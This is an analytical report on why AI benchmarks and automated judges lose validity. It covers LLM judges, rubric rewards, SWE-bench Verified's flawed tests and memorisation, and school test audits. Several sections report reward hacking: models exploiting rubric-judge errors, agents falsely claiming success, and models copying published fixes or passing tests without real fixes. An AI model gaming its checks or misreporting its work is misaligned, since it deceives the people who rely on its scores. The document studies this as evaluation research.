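Arena has had to correct these signals too. Until September 2026, one of them scored models on whether they fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. This gave models that made many mistakes more chances to score well, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge. In October, it replaced the simple rules another signal used to spot failed computer commands with a language-model judge, because the rules had flagged some correct commands as failures and missed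 some real failures. Many models' scores changed as a result.

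## Automated judges and rubrics built from human verdicts

Developers who use a language model to give verdicts in place of people, as Arena did to spot failed commands, usually start by collecting some human verdicts. They instruct or train the model to reproduce them and report how often it agrees with people. They then use this automated judge thousands of times to compare systems, pick the best of several answers or supply the reward in training.

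*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that learns to predict human ratings from only about 80 rated examples. A language model proposes 17 new measures for the task, most of them single criteria or short rubrics, and the program adds them to a library of 48 existing ones. The program then picks the measures that seem relevant, applies them to the rated examples and fits a regression that weights each measure by how well it predicts the human ratings.

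The researchers tested AutoMetrics on five tasks using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs a judge orders as people do, minus the share it reverses. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, AutoMetrics scored 0.38 on product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for a judge given only the human annotators' instructions. On code suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected, it scored 0.15, compared with 0.03. AutoMetrics did better on both tasks, but if there are no ties, a tau of 0.38 means that it orders 69% of pairs as people do, and 0.15 means 57%. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it scored −0.03 on travel plans, which is no better than chance.

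An imperfect judge can still be a useful target. Ryan and colleagues used one of their formulas as a reward and report that it worked as well as a reward that a program could verify.

### Why overall agreement can mislead

An automated judge's agreement figure measures how closely it matches human raters on the answers they rated, which are mostly ordinary outputs of existing systems. Tuning a system to the judge then favours whatever the judge scores highest, including answers that score well only because of the judge's errors.

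Suppose people and an automated judge both assess 1,000 answers and agree on 850 of them. The judge passes the higher-scoring half.

| Judge's score | Answers | Judge's verdict | Answers people approve | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 50 | Pass | 20 | 40% |
| Rest of the upper half | 450 | Pass | 390 | 87% |
| Lower half | 500 | Fail | 60 | 88% |

People approve 470 of the 1,000 answers. They approve 410 of the 500 that the judge passes, or 82%, so the judge works well as a filter. But people approve only 40% of the judge's top 50 answers, so a developer who keeps only those does worse than by choosing at random. If the judge's errors had been spread evenly, people would have approved 85% of the top 50, and the overall agreement would have been the same. If a developer trains a system until most of its answers resemble the top 50, agreement will also fall towards 40%, although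 the judge has not changed.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models matched the human verdicts about 70% to 74% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while the human raters had agreed with one another on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, a panel of such models would often agree on the wrong verdict. Researchers have also shown that automated judges can give high scores to empty answers.

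### Choosing between answers to the same question

An automated judge can agree with people for reasons that don't help it select the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from versions of Meta's Llama, and each had a stored reference score that Landesberg treated as the truth.

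Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. But when GPT-5 was used to choose the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 gave those answers low scores, but this doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the comparisons within a prompt ended in a tie. In Landesberg's example, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer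 has to pick at random and gets 0.74 on average.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both shares are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The gains were also less consistent in a stricter test with four answers.

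The study covers one round of selection with a fixed judge, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains against that judge. Landesberg also didn't check the reference scores against voters' choices. The weakness matters less for benchmarks that compare whole models over many prompts, where overall agreement can be an appropriate test.

### Judges that give failed agents a pass

Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are harder to judge than models that give single answers. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the booking failed. In a test, a program can check the airline's database, but in real use developers often have only a record of what the agent did, and they ask a language model whether the agent succeeded.

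Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that overall agreement is the wrong test for an automated judge. Failing a successful run only leads to a second attempt, whereas passing a failed run can put a broken agent into service. They had a program repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric, keeping versions that better matched the true outcomes of a set of runs. On a simulated customer-service test, the rate at which the judge passed failed runs fell from 0.173 with a generic rubric to 0.115. This is a drop of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half, and it comes from only three runs. Overall agreement did not change significantly.

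Better instructions may not be enough to make a judge accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell runs where an agent wrongly reported success from runs that really succeeded. The score is the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of runs, one of each kind, so guessing scores 0.5. On one customer-service test, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any of several sets of instructions, even when given a full description of the correct outcome. On a second test, GPT-4o scored only 0.537 with a checklist of what to look for. A purpose-built detector scored 0.953 on the same runs, so they contained enough evidence to tell the two kinds apart.

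Sometimes a judge's input leaves out the evidence it needs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four of the fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs, whose text was identical, just as often, so it had detected nothing. When the same model checked every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The setting was artificial and the faults were clear-cut, but the result shows that a judge's input can matter more than its ability.

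Other judges are too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with expert labels on 292 runs by web agents, 32% of them successful. When the language-model judges passed a run, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Those figures imply that they passed at most about 9% of the failed runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents, describes several reasons for such strictness, including relying too much on the last screenshot and missing a setting that changed without any visible sign.

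That study also found that judges can work well on benchmarks that weren't used to choose them. The researchers set aside one benchmark, chose the judge that performed best on the rest, and tested it on the one they had set aside. In five such trials, the chosen judge's accuracy was between 85.7% and 92.1%, at most 4.5 percentage points below that of the best judge for that benchmark. But these trials did not involve agents that developers had tuned to score well with the judge.

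### Turning physicians' judgements into points

Rubrics break a verdict into smaller questions, which should make a judge less likely to rely on a general impression. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a well-known example. The physicians who wrote its criteria gave each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total.

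Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric might give 10 points for advising urgent care, 6 for asking the baby's age and 4 for explaining how to take a temperature. It might subtract 8 for recommending a dose without knowing the baby's weight. A reply that advises urgent care and asks the baby's age, but recommends a dose without knowing the weight, gets 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points out of a possible 20, or 40%.

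The criteria cover only what the physicians thought to ask for, and a language model judges whether a reply meets them. A reply can therefore earn undeserved points if the model wrongly marks a criterion as met, or if the reply meets every criterion but is still bad.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, uses rubrics of this kind for training. A language model writes criteria for each question with the help of a reference answer. During training, a judge checks the system's answers against the criteria, and the weighted total becomes the reward. On HealthBench, this system scored higher than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. Human experts contribute only indirectly, through the reference answers, because a model writes most of the criteria.

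### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

Some of the same researchers later examined how systems exploit such rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions. The judge that gave the rewards was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

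Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the system had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge during training | Subject | New credits that the panel unanimously rejected |
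|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system's HealthBench score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. This was hard to predict from the judge's 83% agreement rate on ordinary answers.

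The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the same general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

The other problem lies in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical system's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel's models preferred the trained system on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained system on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained system's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower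 for conciseness.

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing things. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that checked for truth or penalised something undesirable made up 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should include, but they cannot list every way it might become wrong or long-winded. A system that keeps adding relevant-sounding material will therefore gain points even if some of it is false. HealthBench is more balanced, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%, but it showed the same pattern. The evidence for this explanation is correlational because the researchers did not train a system on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem disappeared.

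*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even sharper split in medical consultations. Training on rubric scores raised coverage of the expected content by five points, while a measure of the answers' appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting value. In one example, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared 2,000 characters into the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, but in this study the pattern appeared in every repeated run and at both model sizes. Without seeing a rubric, judges from two model families preferred the untrained system, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss. Developers are therefore likely to underestimate the damage if they check a tuned system with a judge from the same model family as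 the one used in training.

Rubric scores can also become uninformative when they reach the maximum. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a system wrote eight answers to each prompt during training. Late in one run, all eight received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric could no longer rank those answers. Some answers had gained credit for including a statement that they were correct.

Language models did the re-judging in all of these comparisons, so it is unknown whether physicians would also prefer the untrained systems. The models on the panel in Mahmoud's study agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but only on single criteria, not on which answer was better overall. However, automated judges tend to favour long answers, so length bias cannot explain why they preferred the untrained system's more concise answers.

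### Tests for reward models

If a reward model's quality decides how well training goes, developers need a way to test it first. Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench in 2024. It pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply, and a reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better one higher. RewardBench 2, from 2025, uses new prompts and mostly asks the model to find the one good reply among four. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, partly because random guessing is right a quarter of the time instead of half.

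RewardBench 2 also tested whether reward models with higher scores produced better systems. They mostly did in best-of-n selection, which makes sense because the benchmark is itself a small best-of-n selection. The score was a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could still produce a worse system if it came from a different model family than the system being trained. The paper therefore advises developers not to simply pick the top model on the leaderboard.

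The reasoning reward models that scored better on a fixed test but usually trained worse systems are further evidence of this. Both kinds of RewardBench item are also written before training begins, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, including some that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Gehrmann raises a more basic objection, that a general ranking of reward models has limited value. Reward models have to reflect the policies of the company that uses them, for example on which requests to refuse, so a model that suits one company may be wrong for another. Specialised tests are more promising. On a set of difficult translation comparisons, a 2022 evaluation model with only 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, with 59% against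 77% for texts translated from Chinese.

### How many human verdicts a judge can replace

One way to use a judge safely is to keep some human verdicts and use them to correct it. Suppose people check 500 of a system's answers and a judge checks 100,000. The developer takes the judge's average score and adjusts it by the average difference between the human and automated verdicts on the 500 answers. This removes the judge's overall bias relative to those people. If the judge checks enough answers and the developer weights its verdicts in the best way, the share of human verdicts saved is

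ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on this system's answers.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, proves that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. The judge can then replace at most half of the human verdicts, however many answers it checks. This limit usually applies to the newest and strongest models, because no better model is available to judge them.

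For example, suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of its answers. If, out of 100 answers, the judge accepts five of the ten wrong ones and rejects five of the 90 right ones, the correlation is 0.44, and the developer needs 800 human verdicts instead of 1,000, a saving of only 20%. In the best case for a judge with the same accuracy, it rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, and the saving rises to 44%. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would save nothing.

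Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows. The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the system, for instance because it has an answer key. The limit also concerns the precision of a score, and is calculated as if the human verdicts were correct. If the people who gave those verdicts share a bias, the corrected score will contain it too.

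### Criteria that change during the grading

Validators do not always know what they are looking for, though all of these methods assume they do. Shreya Shankar and colleagues reported this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task, has a person grade some outputs and then selects automated checks that match the grades. Nine people who worked with language models tried it.

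The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw an unexpected kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they conclude that some criteria cannot be set before people have seen the outputs.

Criteria drift differs from chance error because a person may have good reasons for judging the tenth output more strictly than the first. Drift can also make judgments worse, if people lower their standards to what the system can do. In either case, stored verdicts may mix several standards, and a judge trained on them will learn something in between. Tuning makes this more serious because a tuned system is likely to make new kinds of mistakes. People would notice these and add them to their criteria, but the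 stored rubric doesn't change.

### TASTE, a benchmark of expert preferences

For some tasks, human opinion is almost the only available standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures agreement with experienced researchers.

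The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Four researchers scored each set separately, from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Afterward, their strongly confident preferences matched those of the other pair, which had discussed the proposals separately, 68% of the time. Agreement between pairs is better evidence than agreement within a pair, where one researcher may have persuaded the other. Some of the early disagreements had ordinary causes, such as a misread proposal.

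The team then kept only comparisons with a difference of at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The filter makes the answer key more reliable but limits the benchmark to the clearer cases. Researchers agreed at about chance level on less confident preferences.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not, so the comparison with people is not quite equal. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

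According to the same exchange, AI companies would probably vary their training methods and keep those that score well on such a benchmark. This is risky with only 92 pairs, because the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points. If a company tried 20 training methods on such a model and none improved its judgement, the best would still score about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5.

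Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Models may do better at judging research whose results can be measured. In the online discussion, one of the test's creators expects developers to build tests based on such research and tune models to them, but is unsure how far the skill will carry over to research that can be judged only by people's opinions.

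## Expert-checked coding tasks: the rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Code seems easier to judge than a research proposal because a program can run it. SWE-bench Verified therefore needed software engineers only once, to check its tasks, and automated tests then scored every system. A model can't gain points on such tests by sounding confident or friendly. Even so, OpenAI, which created the benchmark in August 2024, stopped using it 18 months later.

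### How engineers chose the 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each problem, someone had reported a fault or requested a change, and a developer had later supplied a fix with tests. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, a program runs tests that failed before the developer's fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before it and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

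The developers had written these tests to check their own fix, so some tests reject other good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The test checks for a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

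OpenAI uses coding scores to judge how dangerous its models might become if they act on their own, and it worried that unfair tasks made the models look less capable than they were. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. They rated two problems from 0 to 3: an unclear task description, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task that scored 2 or 3 on either problem or had another serious fault.

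This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, from which OpenAI took 500. Reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores were also higher than on original tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

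Reviewers rated tests only for being too strict. They could mention tests that were too easy to pass only in a box for other comments. They also did not rate whether passing code would be good enough for the project to use.

### From 33% to 94%

OpenAI published the reviewers' labels, and other researchers soon reused them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) trained a language model on them to judge the quality of new tasks, and acknowledges that the model makes mistakes.

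The benchmark score became a standard part of model launches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes its use in sales presentations and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who routinely used outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%.

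Some of the gains came from better scaffolds, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On a smaller version of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another. A developer can therefore get a much higher score by trying several scaffolds and keeping the best. This isn't necessarily gaming, because customers can benefit from a better scaffold too.

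### The audit of February 2026

As progress slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed.

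In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults. The other seven tasks had various problems.

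The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited, but only 16.4% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failure, so such tests were probably more common in that group than in the rest. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those reliably, their tests accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. The 16.4% is best read as a minimum. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also gives Epoch's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

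A surprising number of flaws got past all three reviewers. If each reviewer had independently missed one flaw in five, all three would have missed fewer than one in a hundred, leaving only about nine flawed tasks. Independent mistakes would explain the 82 that remained only if each reviewer missed about 40% of flaws. The reviewers may instead have tended to miss the same flaws. For example, a test that requires a certain function name can look reasonable until a capable model writes a correct solution with a different name and fails.

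### Remembered fixes

Many companies train their models on public code, which includes the projects in SWE-bench and the fixes for its tasks. OpenAI warned of this in 2024, and became concerned about its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter might have appeared in a later version of Django.

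OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples, but not how many tasks each model had memorized.

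Memorization is especially useful when the tests are unfair. A model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" can pass the pylint task, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail it. The reviewers' mistakes therefore favored models that had seen the answers.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model lacking it could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved more than 50 of them, even if it solved every other task. Readers on the online forum Hacker News noticed this mismatch. Memorisation is one explanation, but a strong model might also guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI itself called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the tasks for signs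 of memorisation and leaving out those flagged.

Some tasks also contained their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of successful solutions on SWE-bench, which found that in 32.67% of cases the fix appeared in the issue report or its comments. Reviewers for SWE-bench Verified rated whether a description had too little detail, but they did not rate whether it revealed too much of the solution.

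Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models benefit from familiarity with the projects. They disguised the code by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting passages without changing their behavior. They also reworded the task descriptions, but kept the faults and tests the same.

| Model | Original score | Score with disguised code |
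|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions had almost no effect. To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks too new to be in GPT-5.4-mini's training data. The model solved 19 with or without the disguise. This is weak evidence by itself, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of steps the model took is stronger evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

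So familiarity raised these models' scores by roughly 6 to 14 points. Some of that gain is deserved, since a human programmer who knows Django well would also fix its bugs faster. The experiment can't separate knowledge of a project from memory of a particular fix.

### What maintainers would accept

Passing the tests does not mean that a project would want the code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that, for the study, four maintainers (the developers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes.

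The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted the rest as rejected. The maintainers were not told who had written each change.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 fixes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its code on 24%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below the test pass rate.

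Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as they reject good human code. But they may have recognised some of the old human fixes and accepted them for that reason. The 68% would then be too high, and the true gap would be smaller than 24 points.

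Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests missed a fault they were meant to catch. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) had already found such cases in the original benchmark, including changes that passed although the model had edited the wrong files. The third case is different because the tests were never designed to measure quality.

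The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers included only models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed over time.

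METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

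In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI had found unfair tests in most of the tasks it audited. These findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a model can also write a bad solution to a task with unfair tests. METR also did not choose the changes at random.

### The successor and its flaws

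OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro* how they tried to avoid the older benchmark's problems. They used projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from startups. People added a list of requirements to each task and named any functions that the tests would look for. The reference fixes were longer, averaging 107 lines across four files.

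Only 731 of the 1,865 tasks are public. Another 276 use the startups' code, and Scale AI kept the remaining 858 private to check later whether developers had overfitted to the public ones.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents investigated under a researcher's supervision. The agents judged 200 to be broken. Engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249. The problems included unfair tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra criticises the company for not publishing its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, because outsiders can't check them or rescore models on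 the sound tasks.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the public tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the total. The share of tasks that had been unfair may be lower, because for 223 tasks they changed only the files used for grading. They mostly corrected the instructions and left the hidden tests almost untouched. When they corrected an instruction because a reviewer had found a flaw, an engineer who had never seen the original task had to solve the new version from its text.

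In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction led models to answer "Sample.app", and every system failed. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems solved it. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 scored 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark therefore caused many of the earlier failures, although the models may have memorized some of the fixes, which predate them.

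### Answers found during the test

A model can also find an answer while taking the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its own records for such behaviour. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025, defining cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. Some models had looked up later versions of the code, and others had passed the tests without properly fixing the fault.

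On SWE-bench Verified, successful cases of these two kinds made up only 0.1% and 0.2% of the records. Both figures are minimums, and CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Rates were much higher in other tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model copied the published fix on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up about 16% of the public tasks.

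Evaluators can block this access without new human verdicts. Dan and colleagues cut off the internet while the model worked, removed later versions of the code, and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 scored its 99.4% under these conditions, so it did not look up the fixes during the test.

### How much of this was tuning

The benchmark's known flaws pushed scores in opposite directions. Unfair tests lowered them by up to 16 points, while remembered fixes and lenient tests raised them. A model that could properly fix every bug might score 84% because of unfair tests, or 94% if it remembered what some of those tests required. The higher score would be closer to its real ability, but 10 points of it would come from memory. So nobody can work out the effect of tuning by subtracting the other errors from a score.

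Choosing the best-scoring version of a system can raise its reported score by chance, but this explains only a little of the rise from 33% to 94%. With 500 tasks and a true score of 80%, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about three points too high, and less if the versions solve many of the same tasks. Systems have also improved on related benchmarks. According to the reference page *SWE-bench*, Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 24 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 32 points higher on a version with images. Developers could have tuned for all of these, but gains this broad don't look like adaptation to one set of 500 tasks.

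Training models to pass tests may have contributed more to the gap that METR found. Developers train coding models on tasks in the same format and reward code that passes, however untidy it is. CAISI's *Background* notes that such training can also teach models to exploit loopholes. However, tests that ignore quality would leave a gap even if nobody had tuned a model to them. The oldest model in METR's study came out in June 2024, before SWE-bench Verified existed. METR estimated that it could complete four-minute tasks half the time when judged by the tests, but only two-minute tasks when judged by maintainers.

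For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same estimates were 50 minutes and 8 minutes. METR warns that the apparent growth in the gap is too uncertain to rely on. The models also differed in size, training data and much else. To measure the effect of tuning, maintainers would have to review code from the same model before and after its developer trained it to pass tests, and METR had no such pair.

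## Ways to detect the loss and slow it

To find out how much of a gain comes from tuning, researchers need a second measure that nobody has tuned for. Education researchers have used such measures for decades because schools under pressure to raise test scores face much the same temptation as AI developers.

### An audit test for schools

In the early 1990s Kentucky began judging its schools by their pupils' results on a new state test, KIRIS, and scores soon rose. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) checked whether pupils had really learned more by comparing the gains with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, a federal test, because it carries no rewards or penalties for schools.

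Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). Koretz told the newspaper that the state gains were "bogus". Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

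An audit like this compares gains rather than score levels. Pupils may not try as hard on a test without consequences, but if they try equally little each time, the change in their scores is still informative. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) make this argument in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, an audit of Texas's state test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of pupils, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national trend, but state test scores rose even more. The gains on the state test therefore included both real improvement and inflation.

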